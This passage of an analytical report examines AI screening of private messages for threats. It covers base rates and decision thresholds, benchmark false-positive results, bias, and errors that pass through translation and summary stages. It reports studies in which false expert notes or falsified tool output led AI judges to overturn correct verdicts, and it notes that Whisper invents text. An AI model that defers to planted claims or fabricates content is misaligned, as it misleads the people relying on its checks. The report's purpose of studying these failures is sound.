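Suppose the agency rates the harm of one wasted second reading as 1, a wrongful arrest as 10,000 and a missed threat as 40,000. These values are invented, but any agency that acts on flags implicitly uses some such values.

| Action | Cost if the message is harmless | Cost of not acting on a real threat | Act if the probability exceeds |
|---|---|---|---|
| Second reading | 1 | 40,000 | 0.0025% |
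| Arrest | 10,000 | 40,000 | 20% |

A flag in the running example has a 0.9% chance of being correct, which is easily high enough to justify a second reading but far too low to justify an arrest. A message the model did not flag has about a 0.001% chance of being a threat, which is too low to justify even a second reading.

The agency needs a different probability threshold for giving a flag a second reading than for making an arrest. If it required a 20% probability before a second reading, analysts would ignore a typical flag and could miss all 90 threats. If it allowed arrests at 0.0025%, police would arrest 9,999 harmless people along with the 90. The agency needs to read first and consider an arrest only if the reading turns up new evidence. To raise the probability from 0.9% to 20%, that evidence would need a likelihood ratio of about 28.

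The cost of not making an arrest also depends on what else the agency can do. If officers could watch a suspect closely enough to prevent three-quarters of the harm, failing to arrest a real attacker would cost 10,000 instead of 40,000. The threshold for an arrest would then rise to 50%.

### How many false flags is a missed attack worth?

Supporters of broad screening would say 40,000 is far too low. Under the rule, arresting everyone the model flags makes sense if a missed threat is more than 111 times as bad as a wrongful arrest. Someone comparing a school shooting with a night in a cell could easily think it is. Lurye reported that school officials in Lawrence credit Gaggle with dozens of warnings about imminent suicide or violence. Anne Costello, a school board member, defended the program in 2024 as a trade "for the greater good".

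The harm done by a missed attack is a convincing reason to give flagged text a second reading, but a much weaker reason to arrest someone. Many real threats would never lead to an attack, so the average missed threat does less harm than a massacre. The harm from missed attacks is also a reason to avoid false positives, because officers who are arresting 9,999 harmless people are not looking for the 90 who are dangerous.

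Critics also object to how unevenly the harm is distributed. When police arrest a harmless person, that person suffers all the consequences of the arrest but may gain only a tiny share of the general protection, or none if the threat is in another country. The errors aren't random either, so someone whose work, language or sense of humour resembles a threat, like the journalist in the SKYNET slides, can expect to be flagged more than once.

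The objection from rights goes further. The rule adds up the harms to everybody, so a large enough benefit to the public can justify almost any treatment of one person. The agency could count a rights violation as a very serious harm, but the fear of a bigger attack could still outweigh it. Anyone who thinks people have a right not to be arrested on weak evidence will want a fixed minimum instead, such as a ban on arrests below a certain probability, however much harm a missed attack might do. Defenders of such a minimum have to accept that it will sometimes let an attacker go free.

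Even an agency that agrees on how to weigh missed threats against wrongful arrests may not act on those weights, because the officials who decide face different consequences. A missed attack has victims, a date and often a record of an ignored warning, while a person who was wrongly flagged may never find out, and complains alone if they do. Suppose an official expects to bear the full consequences of a missed threat but only a tenth of those of a wrongful arrest. The official's threshold for an arrest is then $1{,}000/(1{,}000+40{,}000)$, or about 2.4%, instead of 20%.

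The law can increase this imbalance. OpenAI had banned the suspect in a shooting in Tumbler Ridge, Canada, from ChatGPT without telling the police. After the shooting, Van Dort's *Closing the Reporting Gap* proposed that US law require companies to report serious threats. The proposal is modeled on the existing duty to report child exploitation, which carries fines of up to $850,000 for the largest companies if they fail to report. Under a similar law for threats, a company would risk a large fine if it missed a report but pay almost nothing for sending too many.

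Van Dort acknowledges that a police visit can startle people and escalate into serious harm, and proposes that experts review the reports before the police receive them. That would give flagged people some protection if the experts have more than 57 seconds for each report. Companies also face some pressure against reporting too much, from users who value their privacy and from lawsuits like those in Tennessee and Kansas. But people can sue only if someone knows about the flag, and most false positives never lead to a lawsuit.

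## How well do language models tell threats from harmless messages?

The running example assumed that a model flags 1% of harmless messages. In published tests, the figure ranges from zero to 81%, depending on the model, its instructions and the harmless text the testers chose. Many of these tests cover related problems, such as scams, hate speech and disloyal employees, because few researchers have tested current models on threats of violence.

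### Hostile posts that are not threats

For *ThreatCore*, Bruni, Bardazzi and Tesconi (2026) relabelled posts marked as threats or violent speech in seven public datasets. They counted a post as a threat only if it announced harm to a target, typically to intimidate. By that standard, 56% of the posts were not threats. Many were only insulting, and the makers of one dataset had labelled slogans such as "Lock her up!" as threats of legal action. A model trained on the old labels would learn to flag angry posts even when they contain no threat.

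Bruni and colleagues then added about 6,000 machine-written posts, most of them implicit threats that use no violent words. They asked six language models to sort the whole set into explicit threats, implicit threats and non-threats. They also ran Perspective API, a widely used filter for toxic comments.

| Model | Non-threats flagged as threats | Implicit threats recognised |
|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.3 70B | 68% | 89% |
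| Qwen 2.5 7B | 52% | 74% |
| GPT-4o-mini | 44% | 84% |
| GPT-oss 20B | 34% | 78% |
| Grok-3 | 17% | 61% |
| Phi-4 14B | 14% | 46% |
| Perspective API | 0.7% | 0.5% |

The models that recognised more implicit threats generally flagged more harmless posts too. Even if Llama had flagged every real threat, its likelihood ratio would have been below 1.5, so its flags were very weak evidence of a threat. Perspective API had a likelihood ratio of about 30 for explicit threats, but it missed 78% of them.

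These models would probably flag a smaller share of ordinary traffic, because nearly all the harmless posts in this test had already looked like threats to someone. *An Explainable Agentic System for Detection of Conversational Scams with Summary-Based Memory* (2026) measured this effect in a scam detector. The detector's false positive rate was 2.7% on everyday conversations and 6.6% on harmless ones that resembled scams, although the second figure is based on five false alarms in 76 conversations. To interpret a false positive rate, a buyer therefore needs to know what harmless text was tested.

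### Two models with the same F1 score

Researchers often sum up a classifier with its F1 score, which combines precision and sensitivity. If $TP$, $FP$ and $FN$ are the numbers of true positives, false positives and false negatives,

$$F_1 = \frac{2 \times \text{precision} \times \text{sensitivity}}{\text{precision} + \text{sensitivity}} = \frac{2TP}{2TP + FP + FN}$$

A perfect classifier scores 1. The formula leaves out true negatives, the harmless people the classifier correctly did not flag.

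*OrgForge-IT* (Flynt, 2026) tested whether ten models could find disloyal employees in 51 days of messages, logins and file transfers from a simulated company. The main scores cover two insiders, one disgruntled and one stealing data. Each model first examined a period before either had done anything wrong, so any flag was a false positive. The model then chose whom to investigate, read those employees' full records and gave a verdict on each.

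DeepSeek v3.2 and Llama 3.3 70B both caught the two insiders and accused one innocent employee, so each had an F1 score of $4/(4+1+0) = 0.80$. But in the clean period DeepSeek had flagged one of 48 innocent employees, a false positive rate of 0.021, while Llama had flagged 39, a rate of 0.813. Llama then investigated 41 people, and DeepSeek three.

The F1 score did not show this difference because Flynt calculated it from the final verdicts, after Llama had cleared 38 of the 39 innocent people it investigated. If human investigators did that last step, Llama would give them almost 14 times as much work as DeepSeek. An F1 score for the earlier choice of whom to investigate does show the difference, at 0.80 for DeepSeek and 0.09 for Llama. However, the benchmark has only two insiders, so clearing one more innocent person would raise a final score from 0.80 to 1.

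### Tests at lower base rates

In *SITO*, Tuzhykov (2026) tested Tuteliq Detect, a commercial service that screens messages for platforms with young users. The test used 2,332 machine-written cases in English, Ukrainian and mixed speech, about half of them harmful. The cases covered four kinds of fraud and manipulation, gambling harm and bullying, but had no category for threats of violence. The company that paid for the study was working for the vendor, though Tuzhykov says the vendor had no editorial control.

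In English, the service flagged 85% to 94% of the harmful cases, depending on the category, and at most 4.3% of the harmless ones. Tuzhykov projected that at a base rate of 1%, its precision would be 18% to 36% in the three categories with any false positives. The other three had none, but with fewer than 120 harmless cases each, the test could not rule out a false positive rate of about 3%. Cautious estimates of precision that allow for such uncertainty ranged from 8% to 20% across the six categories. At the running example's base rate of 1 in 10,000, the average English results would give a precision of about 0.7%, close to the invented model's 0.9%.

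The service also missed many of the bystander reports that tip lines depend on. It flagged 95% of messages from people doing the harm but only 64% of bystanders' reports of ongoing harm. The service offers optional settings for such reports that might have improved the result, but Tuzhykov did not use them.

In *Unknown Unknowns*, Srivastav, Pape and Schönherr (2026) tested language models as judges of ten kinds of hidden manipulation, such as covert advertising, in other models' answers. They did not study threatening messages, but a falling base rate lowers precision in the same way. When half the answers were manipulative, GPT-4.1 caught 99% of the cases in one category, and 82% of the answers it flagged were manipulative (its precision). With the same error rates, precision would fall to about 19% if 5% of answers were manipulative, and to 4% if 1% were.

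Srivastav and colleagues concluded that newer models did not reliably do better. When nobody told the judges which kinds of manipulation to look for, GPT-5.4 had an F1 score of 0.75 and GPT-4.1 had 0.77, on a test set that was half manipulative. GPT-5.4 flagged 73% of manipulative answers and 10% of harmless ones, while GPT-4.1 flagged 80% and 19%. GPT-5.4 was therefore roughly 7 times as likely to flag a manipulative answer as a harmless one, and GPT-4.1 roughly 4 times. If manipulation were rare, GPT-5.4's flags would be about 1.7 times as likely to be correct as GPT-4.1's, but it would miss more of the manipulative answers.

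### Jokes, quotations, anger and victims

A joke can use the same words as a threat. People tell them apart by knowing who is speaking to whom and what happened earlier, which may not be clear from a single message. Even human researchers need a list of exceptions. For example, the rules for labelling encouragement of violence in *Characterizing Delusional Spirals through Human-LLM Chat Logs* (2026) exclude video games, fiction, role-play and metaphor.

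Models don't reliably apply exceptions for mild, joking or quoted language. In *Evaluating Criterion-Conditioned Behaviour of Large Language Models in Content Moderation*, Zhang, Peng and Loftin (2026) gave GPT-5.2, Gemini 2.5 Pro and two other models a rule about offensive wording that excluded these uses, but the models often flagged them anyway. Under a different rule, based on whether the author meant harm, GPT-5.2 found only 33% of the harmful comments in one dataset and Gemini found 25%. The reference answers came from GPT-4.1's scores, but the majority view of five human annotators matched more than 80% of them in a sample of 200.

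Models can mistake a reply for hate speech when it quotes a hateful statement to object to it. *Harm Is Behavioural, Moderation Is Lexical* (Sabadin, Harding and Kingston, 2026) found that a small safety model, Qwen3Guard 0.6B, flagged about two-thirds of such replies as unsafe. Its developers built it to screen requests to chatbots, which may explain part of the failure. The service that Tuzhykov tested flagged none of 133 warnings and educational texts, so software can sometimes tell harmful messages from harmless ones that discuss harm, at least in machine-written examples.

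A model produces a false positive when it mistakes an angry wish that someone would suffer for a plan to hurt them. A moderation prompt printed in *Not All Drift Is a Mechanism* (2026) tells the model not to "infer a threat from anger" or from a statement that someone deserves to suffer.

Models can also mistake victims for threats. If a woman writes that her former partner has promised to kill her, an analyst should read the message urgently, but she is not the dangerous person. In Flynt's simulation, an insider tricked a colleague called Chris by phone and then logged in to Chris's account. All ten models linked the call to the login, but eight still rated Chris suspicious or a likely threat. Claude Opus 4.6 and Devstral 2 cleared him. Opus detected that the login came from an unfamiliar type of device while Chris was working normally on his own device. Claude Sonnet 4.6 also detected his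 normal logins but still rated him suspicious.

Slang and code words cause both missed threats and false positives. Extremist groups develop private vocabularies, which *IYKYK* (2025) calls "cryptolects", and a model that doesn't recognize a code word will classify it as harmless. If an analyst adds the word to the prompt, the model may then flag people who use it in its ordinary sense.

### Dialect, language and religion

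The best-documented group bias concerns African American English. Sabadin and colleagues cite research from 2019 in which classifiers were up to twice as likely to label tweets in this dialect offensive. Ghimire (2025) found in *How AI Fails* that toxic-bert, an older but widely used classifier, scored text in the dialect as 1.8 times more toxic on average than text in standard American English.

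Newer language models may have a less visible form of this bias. *Dialect vs Demographics* (2026) describes research in which models described African Americans positively when the text mentioned race, but made negative judgements when only the dialect suggested race. In *LLMs Silently Correct African American English* (2026), all six models tested preferred standard English even when the surrounding text was in African American English. Neither finding shows how often a current model mistakes the dialect for a threat.

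The evidence on religion is also indirect. *Beyond the pale* (2026), a study of extremist text in training data, cites *Large language models associate Muslims with violence*, a 2021 paper by Abid, Farooqi and Zou. Such an association could make a model more likely to flag a harmless message that mentions a mosque. To find out, a tester would have to give current models pairs of messages that differ only in the religion they mention, and compare how often the models flag each version.

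Performance also varies by language, and larger models have not removed the differences. Sabadin and colleagues, two of whom work for Tuteliq, tested how well five open systems told hateful posts from similar harmless ones in eleven languages. They scored each system by AUC, where 0.50 is chance. Across nine of the languages, the average AUC rose from 0.65 for the small Qwen3Guard to 0.81 for its larger version. In Arabic it rose only from 0.55 to 0.59, and in Hindi written in Latin letters it stayed at 0.54.

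The false positive rate alone can hide a model's poor performance in a language. The larger Qwen3Guard flagged fewer harmless posts in Hindi than in any other language, at 20%, but it also missed 77% of the implicit hate in Hindi. Results are not always worse in less common languages. Tuzhykov found that the commercial service caught at least as much harm in Ukrainian and in Surzhyk, a mixture of Ukrainian and Russian, as in English.

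### What a confidence score means

A language model may write "90%" when asked how sure it is that a message is a threat. This number, like the model's explanations, may be wrong, so someone has to check it by collecting many messages with that score and finding out how many were threats.

A score that passes this check can still mislead if the base rate changes. Suppose half the messages in a test set are threats, and 90% of the messages with a score of 90% are threats. That score multiplies the odds of a threat by nine, from 1:1 to 9:1. In the running example, the odds start at 1:9,999, so the same evidence raises them to 9:9,999, a probability of about 0.09%. An analyst who reads the score as a 90% chance that the message is a threat will overestimate the probability about a thousandfold.

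The same score can also mean different things in different languages. One classifier that Sabadin and colleagues tested typically gave harmless posts a score of 0.03 in French and 0.83 in Portuguese. With a threshold of 0.5 for both languages, it flagged 42% of the harmless French posts and 58% of the harmless Portuguese ones. It missed 54% of the implicit hate in French and 25% in Portuguese. An agency that uses one threshold for every language may apply very different standards without knowing it.

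Running the same message again can change the decision too. Tuzhykov sent every case to the same version of the service three times, and 3.2% of the cases did not get the same decision each time.

### Changing the instructions

Srivastav and colleagues gave their judges prompts that defined only the kind of manipulation to look for, all ten kinds, or none. The table shows the share of harmless answers each judge flagged, followed by the share of manipulative answers it missed.

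| Instructions | GPT-4.1 | GPT-5.4 | o3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| One kind defined | 10% / 12% | 11% / 18% | 10% / 22% |
| All ten defined | 29% / 9% | 21% / 18% | 13% / 33% |
| No definitions | 19% / 20% | 10% / 27% | 3% / 52% |

Claude Opus 4 changed even more, flagging 15% of harmless answers with one definition and 66% with none. However, all three models in the table flagged more harmless answers with ten definitions than with none, perhaps because each definition added another possible reason to flag an answer. An agency that gives its model a long list of threat types could have the same problem.

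A new instruction may also not work as intended. Zhang and colleagues asked models to judge the same text under two rules, one about harmful intent and one about practical instructions for causing harm. The question "how do I kill a person and get away with it?" suggests intent but contains no instructions, yet Llama 3.1 70B flagged it under both rules. In a set of chatbot conversations where the two rules called for different answers, GPT-5.2 answered correctly under both only 17% of the time.

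Sometimes a new prompt makes little difference. When Flynt rewrote the instructions for four models, the F1 scores of their verdicts stayed the same, and the largest change in the clean period was one extra false flag among the 48 employees. But a new prompt may also double the number of people flagged. Nobody can tell in advance which will happen, so an agency needs to measure its error rates again after every change of prompt.

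### Reading a message and predicting an attack

A model that interprets a message correctly can identify whether it contains a threat, but that does not establish whether the author will carry it out.

Violent language may be a poor guide to violent plans. Hurt (2025), in *Perseus’s Shield*, studied 14 real threat texts and found more hostility in those whose writers did not go on to commit violence. Fourteen texts are far too few to support a general rule, but the finding is a reason not to assume that the angriest message is the most dangerous.

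Research on predicting violence is much weaker than research on classifying text. Kozhevnikova, Yukhnenko and colleagues (2025), in *Machine learning for violence prediction*, reviewed 38 studies of models that estimate who will become violent and rated 31 of them at high risk of bias. Only three studies tested a model on data from another place or time, and only eight reported whether the model's probabilities matched what happened. In the two studies of extremism, 1,420 of the 2,328 people (61%) were positive cases, so the results are a poor guide to screening the public, where such cases are much rarer.

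*Predicting the descent into extremism and terrorism* (2025) reports experiments in which a classifier sorted quotations that already had labels, a task closer to reading than to predicting. The classifier found 97% of the terrorist quotations and 81% of the extremist ones. Finding every extremist quotation would have required accepting a high proportion of false positives.

More capable models should read text more accurately. The larger Qwen3Guard beat the smaller one in most languages, and Claude Opus cleared Chris when two smaller Claude models did not. The newest models may do better than these results suggest, since the general-purpose models tested above are all older than Claude Opus 5.5, which wrote about half of Tuzhykov's test cases.

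Predicting an attack depends on facts the message may not contain, such as whether the author has a gun or will change his mind. Developers also have few outcomes to learn from, and when police intervene, nobody finds out what the person would have done. A model that also reads purchases and search histories might predict better, but it would have to be tested against what people later did. None of the ten models in Flynt's simulation flagged an insider before the misconduct began, which was correct because the records contained no sign of misconduct before then.

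### Missing tests on real intelligence traffic

No public test appears to measure a language model's false positives on real intelligence traffic at a realistic base rate, though an agency may have run one in secret. *Large Language Models for Detection of Life-Threatening Texts* (2025) found only a few studies of life-threatening language in English.

The closest public studies each lack something important:

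- Nitzl, Cyran and colleagues (2025), in *The use of artificial intelligence in military intelligence*, had 30 people analyse a poison gas attack in Syria. Those with an AI tool gave better assessments under time pressure, but the material was 50 news articles, and the experiment did not measure false flags.
- Riedman, in *Can AI and LLMs like ChatGPT assess school shooting threats?*, describes a test of six leading models on invented scenarios based on 1,000 real school threats. It examined how much judgements of the same case vary.
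- *Scalable Threat Detection in Customer Interactions Using LLMs and LLM-as-Judge Framework* describes a system that screens real customer calls and social media posts for threats to a company. Angry customers are a different population from the people an intelligence agency monitors.
- Rieger, Shah and colleagues (2026), in *Possibilities and limitations of using large language models (LLMs) for alert classification*, had eight models triage 178 computer security alerts. Some models caught most of the severe alerts, but they also gave high priority to many that did not deserve it. A simple older classifier had the best F1 score at separating real alerts from false ones.

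Most test sets also contain far too many positive cases. In Bruni and colleagues' set, 44% of the posts were threats before they added machine-written ones, and half of Tuzhykov's cases were harmful. By comparison, *Beyond the pale* estimated that at least one in 2,000 documents in a sample of training data was extremist, and most extremist documents are probably not threats.

A realistic test would need a lot of harmless text. In the running example, half the flags are correct only if the false positive rate is about 0.009%. To show with 95% confidence that a model's rate is that low, a tester would need to run the model on about 33,000 harmless messages and get no false flags. Tuzhykov's test had 1,153 harmless cases. An agency that screens a million messages a day would collect enough harmless text for such a test within an hour, and its staff would have to read only the messages the model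 flags.

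## How does an error spread from one stage to the next?

Most of the tests above gave the model the original text. An agency that screens a foreign phone call may instead give the model a summary of a translated transcript, and software may have produced the transcript, the translation and the summary. A mistake made at one of these stages can pass to later ones, which treat it as fact. This is called error propagation, and it can lead a model to flag the wrong person without making a mistake of its own.

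### One phone call in six stages

Suppose an agency intercepts a call in which a man named Omar laughs and tells a friend in Arabic, "I have to take the payment to the wedding hall on Friday or my brother will kill me." The call is invented, but the mistranslation in the table's second row is based on a real one.

| Stage | What happens to the call | What the next stage no longer sees |
|---|---|---|
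| Transcription | The software gets the words right | Omar's laughter |
| Translation | "Payment" becomes "launcher grip" | The Arabic word, which has both meanings |
| Summary | "Speaker will take part of a rocket launcher to a wedding hall on Friday" | The joke about the brother, and the rest of the call, which was about catering |
| Linking to a person | The phone contract is in the name of Omar's cousin Sami, so the summary goes into Sami's file | Any doubt about who was speaking |
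| Scoring | A weapon, a place and a date produce a high score | The words behind the score |
| Report | "Sami is planning to attack a wedding" | The fact that everything rests on one call |

Only the translation and the link to Sami are wrong. The summary matches the translation, and the high score is reasonable for that summary. An analyst who receives only the report has no reason to ask about the word "payment".

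### Transcription and translation

Transcription software can add words as well as lose them. Whisper, OpenAI's model for transcribing and translating speech, can make up text that nobody said, including violent rhetoric. *Israel's use of Microsoft and OpenAI raises questions* (Mednick, Burke and Biesecker, 2025) reported that OpenAI has acknowledged that Whisper makes up text.

Errors in a transcript carry over into a language model's answers, and using a better model does not prevent this. *Analyzing Error Propagation in Korean Spoken QA with ASR-LLM Cascades* (2026) tested four language models on transcripts of spoken questions recorded with background noise. Some models were more accurate than others, but transcription errors lowered accuracy by a similar amount for all of them. A single wrong character could change a question's meaning. Adding a disclaimer to the prompt raised scores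 for exact answers by at most 0.6 percentage points. Models that took the audio directly avoided part of the loss.

In October 2017, Israeli police arrested a Palestinian construction worker over a Facebook post that said "good morning" in Arabic. Facebook had translated it as "attack them" in Hebrew and "hurt them" in English, according to a Haaretz article quoted in Language Log's *"Good morning" considered dangerous* (2017). A police spokeswoman confirmed that officers had arrested the man on suspicion of incitement and soon released him (Magid, *Israeli police arrest Palestinian for 'good morning' Facebook post*, 2017). Haaretz added that no Arabic-speaking officer had read the post before the arrest. The police would neither confirm nor deny the newspaper's account, according to Arab News' *'Good morning' Facebook post leads to arrest of Palestinian* (2017).

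The post included a photo of the man smiling beside a bulldozer, with a coffee and a cigarette. Magid wrote that the police took the photo as further evidence of a planned attack because attackers had used bulldozers before. With the post correctly translated, the photo showed a builder at work. It seemed to support the mistranslation only because the police had already accepted the mistranslation.

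A human check does not catch every mistranslation. The Israeli military says an Arabic-speaking officer must review any translated call used to identify a target. But in February 2025, an Israeli intelligence officer told the Associated Press that a person verifying a translation had at first missed a software error. The software had confused two meanings of an Arabic word, "payment" and the grip on a rocket-propelled grenade's launch tube, which could have put people who were talking about payments on target lists. The officer caught the error only because he happened to be there. Officers said that listening to the original audio takes an extra step.

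Kash Patel's figure of 80% accuracy for the FBI's translation models, which the Washington Examiner also reported, could be the share of words or sentences translated correctly, or the share of material that needs no attention from a linguist. If errors are independent, getting 80% of words right leaves only 11% of ten-word sentences free of errors, and getting 80% of sentences right leaves only about 1% of twenty-sentence conversations free of them. None of these figures would measure how often a translation turns a harmless message into a threat, and software that translates 99% of words correctly could still get "payment" wrong every time.

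### Summaries and named people

A summary that leaves out who made a claim can mislead, whether the claim is hearsay in a tip or a statement in business news. *Arabic Financial NLP* (2026) notes that if software drops a phrase like "management attributed", a company's explanation can look like the journalist's own.

Software that checks summaries may miss such changes. *DIAL-SUMMER* (2026) tested whether language models could find errors in summaries of conversations. GPT-5 was good at detecting when a summary distorted somebody's viewpoint, and fairly good at detecting when it attributed words to the wrong speaker. All the models did poorly at detecting when a summary changed the meaning of what someone said.

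Summarising several documents at once is riskier than summarising one. *Who is the Agent to Blame?* (2026) examined research assistants that divide their work among several AI agents, which are language models that carry out tasks using tools. Agents that summarised a single document made the fewest mistakes. In Nvidia's AI-Q, the mistake rate was 62% for summaries of everything a search had returned, although that figure includes faulty citations. Early-stage agents also hallucinated more than later ones, probably because their developers had given them weaker models. An agency that uses cheap models for transcripts and first summaries takes a similar risk, and the errors pass to all the later stages.

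A correct document can also end up as evidence against the wrong people. The officer who described the "payment" error told the Associated Press that the system had misidentified a list of high school students as potential militants. The list was an exam spreadsheet, titled "finals" in Arabic, with at least 1,000 students' names, and it was attached to several people's profiles. The officer said it was the only incriminating evidence in those files, and that the people could have been wrongly flagged if he had not noticed the mistake.

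Anyone who opened the spreadsheet and could read Arabic would have understood it, but a later stage that recorded only the presence of incriminating material would have contained nothing to reveal the error. Both stories come from one anonymous officer who caught the errors in time, so they do not show how many other errors got through.

### Scores and reports

Errors in earlier stages limit how precise even a perfect classifier can be. Suppose transcription, translation and summarising together turn one harmless message in 1,000 into an explicit threat. In the running example of a million messages, 100 of which are real threats, that creates about 1,000 false ones. A perfect classifier that saw only the summaries would flag all of these roughly 1,100 messages, so its precision would be about 9%. To do better, the agency would have to improve the earlier stages or give the classifier the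 original messages.

A check on the finished report may come too late to catch an error. *The Hallucination Snowball* (2026) followed false claims through a series of language models that wrote financial analysis. Without checks, 60.7% of them survived to the end. A check on the finished analysis reduced that only to 58.4%, because earlier stages had rewritten checkable figures as confident prose. The chance that an error would escape all later checks rose from 25% at the first handover to 89% at the last.

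In other systems, the evidence survives but the software does not use it. *Dependable Long-Horizon LLM Agents* (2026) studied 95 failed runs by AI agents, in which a mistake typically passed through five recorded steps before its effects appeared. In 90% of the failures of one system, Magentic-One, the agents had information that contradicted the mistake but did not use it. Attaching the original audio to a report therefore helps only if the agency requires someone to listen to it.

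### What a second check adds

Suppose a second model checks the 10,089 flags in the running example and has the same error rates as the first. It confirms 90% of the real threats and, if its errors are independent of the first model's, 1% of the harmless messages. That leaves 81 of the 90 true flags and 100 of the 9,999 false ones:

$$\text{precision} = \frac{81}{81 + 100} \approx 45\%$$

The agency loses nine more real threats, but precision rises from 0.9% to 45%.

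Now suppose the second model repeats the first one's mistake on half of the false flags, perhaps because both models read the same bad translation. It confirms all of those, about 5,000, and 1% of the other 5,000, which adds 50:

$$\text{precision} = \frac{81}{81 + 5{,}050} \approx 1.6\%$$

More generally, if the second model repeats the mistake on a share $c$ of the 9,999 false flags and on 1% of the rest, $9{,}999 \times (c + 0.01(1-c))$ false flags remain.

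| Share of false flags on which the mistake is repeated | False flags left | Precision |
|---|---|---|
| 0% | 100 | 45% |
| 1% | 199 | 29% |
| 10% | 1,090 | 7% |
| 50% | 5,050 | 1.6% |
| 100% | 9,999 | 0.8% |

If the second model repeats only 1% of the first model's mistakes, the number of remaining false flags doubles. If it repeats all of them, it removes nine real threats and no false flags, so precision is lower than it would be without a second check.

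An agency can't tell which row applies by testing each model separately, because the second model could flag 1% of all harmless messages in every row. It has to run both models on the same messages and count the harmless ones that both flag.

### Can another language model provide the second check?

Different language models often make similar mistakes. *The Oracle's Fingerprint* (2026) compared 568 forecasts by GPT-4o, Claude and Gemini. The average correlation between two models' errors was 0.77, where 0 means the errors are unrelated and 1 means they rise and fall together exactly. Among human forecasters, the correlation is typically 0.1 to 0.3.

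A model may also miss errors when it checks its own work. In *Verification Mirage* (2026), models judged wrong answers to questions about medical images without knowing which model had written them, and they were more likely to accept their own wrong answers than those of other models.

A second model may also defer to an earlier verdict. In *Grounded but Not Immune*, Brown, Pahwa and colleagues (2026) had four models judge whether an AI agent had completed a task, such as moving records to a new database. The judges could inspect the results themselves. The researchers then repeated the test with a false note claiming that a domain expert had reviewed the work and reached the opposite verdict. The note overturned up to 40% of a judge's correct verdicts. Even a remark from someone who admitted to only skimming the work overturned about 10%.

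In 67% to 75% of the cases where the note misled one of the two Claude judges, the judge had investigated and reached the right conclusion before siding with the expert. On four of the five sets of tasks, false claims of failure overturned more correct verdicts than false claims of success. A flag is also a claim that something is wrong, so a second model that knows about the flag may be too ready to confirm it.

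Brown and colleagues also tried adding an instruction not to defer to earlier verdicts. For Claude Sonnet 4.6, the note then overturned 5% of the judge's correct verdicts, down from 18%. But it also corrected fewer of the judge's wrong verdicts, 12% instead of 30%.

Liu and Gao (2026), in *Trusting the Tool*, found that models resisted false alarms that were specific enough to check. They asked models to look for security flaws in computer code and gave them notes from an analysis tool, some of them falsified. Some of the falsified notes were false alarms about safety checks that the code already had. These did not make any of the eleven model configurations significantly less accurate, because the models often looked at the line in question and found the check. Other notes gave false assurance that a missing check was present, and these reduced the detection of real flaws by up to 19 percentage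 points. One model, deepseek-chat, disputed 80% of the false alarms but only 28% of the false assurances.

The two experiments differ in many ways, but their results probably differ partly because a claim about a line of code is easier to check than an expert's overall verdict. A second model may therefore be more useful if it receives the original call and the claim "the caller mentions a rocket launcher" than if it is told that an earlier model rated the caller a threat. False assurances can also let a false positive go uncorrected. If the second model receives a false note that a linguist has verified the translation, it may never check the word "payment".

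When Liu and Gao had deepseek-chat check each of the tool's claims separately before judging the code, its accuracy on new examples with false assurances rose from 54% to 66%. A second model gained only half as much, which could have been chance. Requiring agents to check results also helped in *When Tools Lie* (2026), where they worked on 31 mathematics problems with tools that sometimes returned corrupted results. The agents lost the most accuracy when they did no checking, and much less when they had to reflect on the results.

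Using a different model can help too. Song (2026), in *When Does a Second Model Help?*, planted 150 errors in 30 code samples, tutorials and presentation scripts written by Claude, then had several models look for them. Two separate reviews by Claude found 43% of the errors, while one by Claude and one by GPT-5.4 found 57%. But two reviews by GPT-5.4 did almost as well as the mixed pair, so GPT-5.4 may have helped because it was a better reviewer rather than a different model. Gemini 2.5 Flash, a cheaper model, did no better than Claude reviewing its own work.

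Claude and GPT-5.4 also missed many of the same errors. In the mixed pair, Claude found 56 errors and GPT-5.4 found 64. Together they found 85, but they would have found about 96 if their misses had been unrelated. Only about 30% of the problems each model reported matched a planted error, although some of the others may have been real faults. A model that objects this often might dismiss some real threats along with the false flags.

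### Circular confirmation

Circular confirmation occurs when several reports seem to corroborate each other but rest on one source. Suppose the agency sends its report on Sami to a partner agency, which writes its own report from it. A model that later searches both databases finds two agencies that suspect Sami, but the only evidence is one mistranslated call. Errors can spread between government watchlists in a similar way, and police data can seem to confirm the predictions that helped produce the data.

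Counting copies as separate evidence can make a weak flag look conclusive. A flag in the running example has a likelihood ratio of 90, which raises the probability of a threat to 0.9%. If somebody treats three copies of it as independent, they multiply the odds by 90 three times:

$$\frac{1}{9{,}999} \times 90^3 \approx 73$$

Odds of 73 to 1 are a probability of about 99%. The correct probability is still 0.9%, because the copies add no evidence.

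Software can find copies by their wording, but reports with different wording may still share a source. *Copies Are Not Confirmations* (2026) tested a method that looks for new names and other details in news reports. The method recognised most copies that language models had reworded, but few of the reports that journalists had written from the same source.

Models can also double-count evidence when they can recognise its common origin. *Recognizing Study Lineage Is Not Enough* (2026) found that models checking medical claims gave too much weight to several papers from one clinical trial, even when they could tell that the papers came from the same trial. Warnings about shared sources can make a model too sceptical. *Double counting in LLM evidence fusion* (2026) cites an experiment in which statements about sources made models give less weight to documents that were not copies.

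Deleting the extra reports would lose information, since one of them may correct the translation. *Recognizing Study Lineage Is Not Enough* notes that the Cochrane Handbook, a guide to reviewing medical research, recommends linking all reports of a study and keeping what is useful in each. An agency could do the same by giving Omar's call a reference number that every later translation, summary and report must include. A search for Sami would then return two reports with the same number, and the analyst could go back to the recording.

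## What has happened where language models already screen private messages?

Companies, schools and at least one army already use AI to screen private messages. OpenAI screens conversations with ChatGPT and reports some users to the police. Unit 8200, the Israeli army's electronic surveillance unit, uses language models to search Palestinians' intercepted conversations. Some US schools scan what students write on school accounts. A false positive may end a ChatGPT user's conversation or lead to a Palestinian being detained for months without trial. Only the schools have given the public any count of their false alarms.

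### The account OpenAI banned before Tumbler Ridge

In June 2025, OpenAI's automated system flagged the ChatGPT account of Jesse Van Rootselaar, a teenager from Tumbler Ridge, a town in western Canada. Staff reviewed and banned the account but did not tell the police. On 10 February 2026, Van Rootselaar killed her mother and 11-year-old brother at home, then five students and an educator at the local secondary school, and finally herself. The attack also injured about 25 people, according to Bloomberg Law's *OpenAI Flagged Canada Suspect Eight Months Before Mass Shooting* (2026).

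O’Leary (2026), OpenAI's vice president of global policy, told Canada's minister of artificial intelligence in a letter that the company made the decision because the reviewers had not found "credible and imminent planning", its threshold for a referral. The Wall Street Journal reported that some of OpenAI's safety staff had wanted to alert the police, according to Vennavally-Rao (2026) in *Ottawa says Tumbler Ridge ChatGPT report raises ‘serious questions’ about OpenAI*.

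The automated system flagged the right person, but the people who read the flag decided that it did not meet the standard for calling the police, so a more accurate model would not have changed the outcome.

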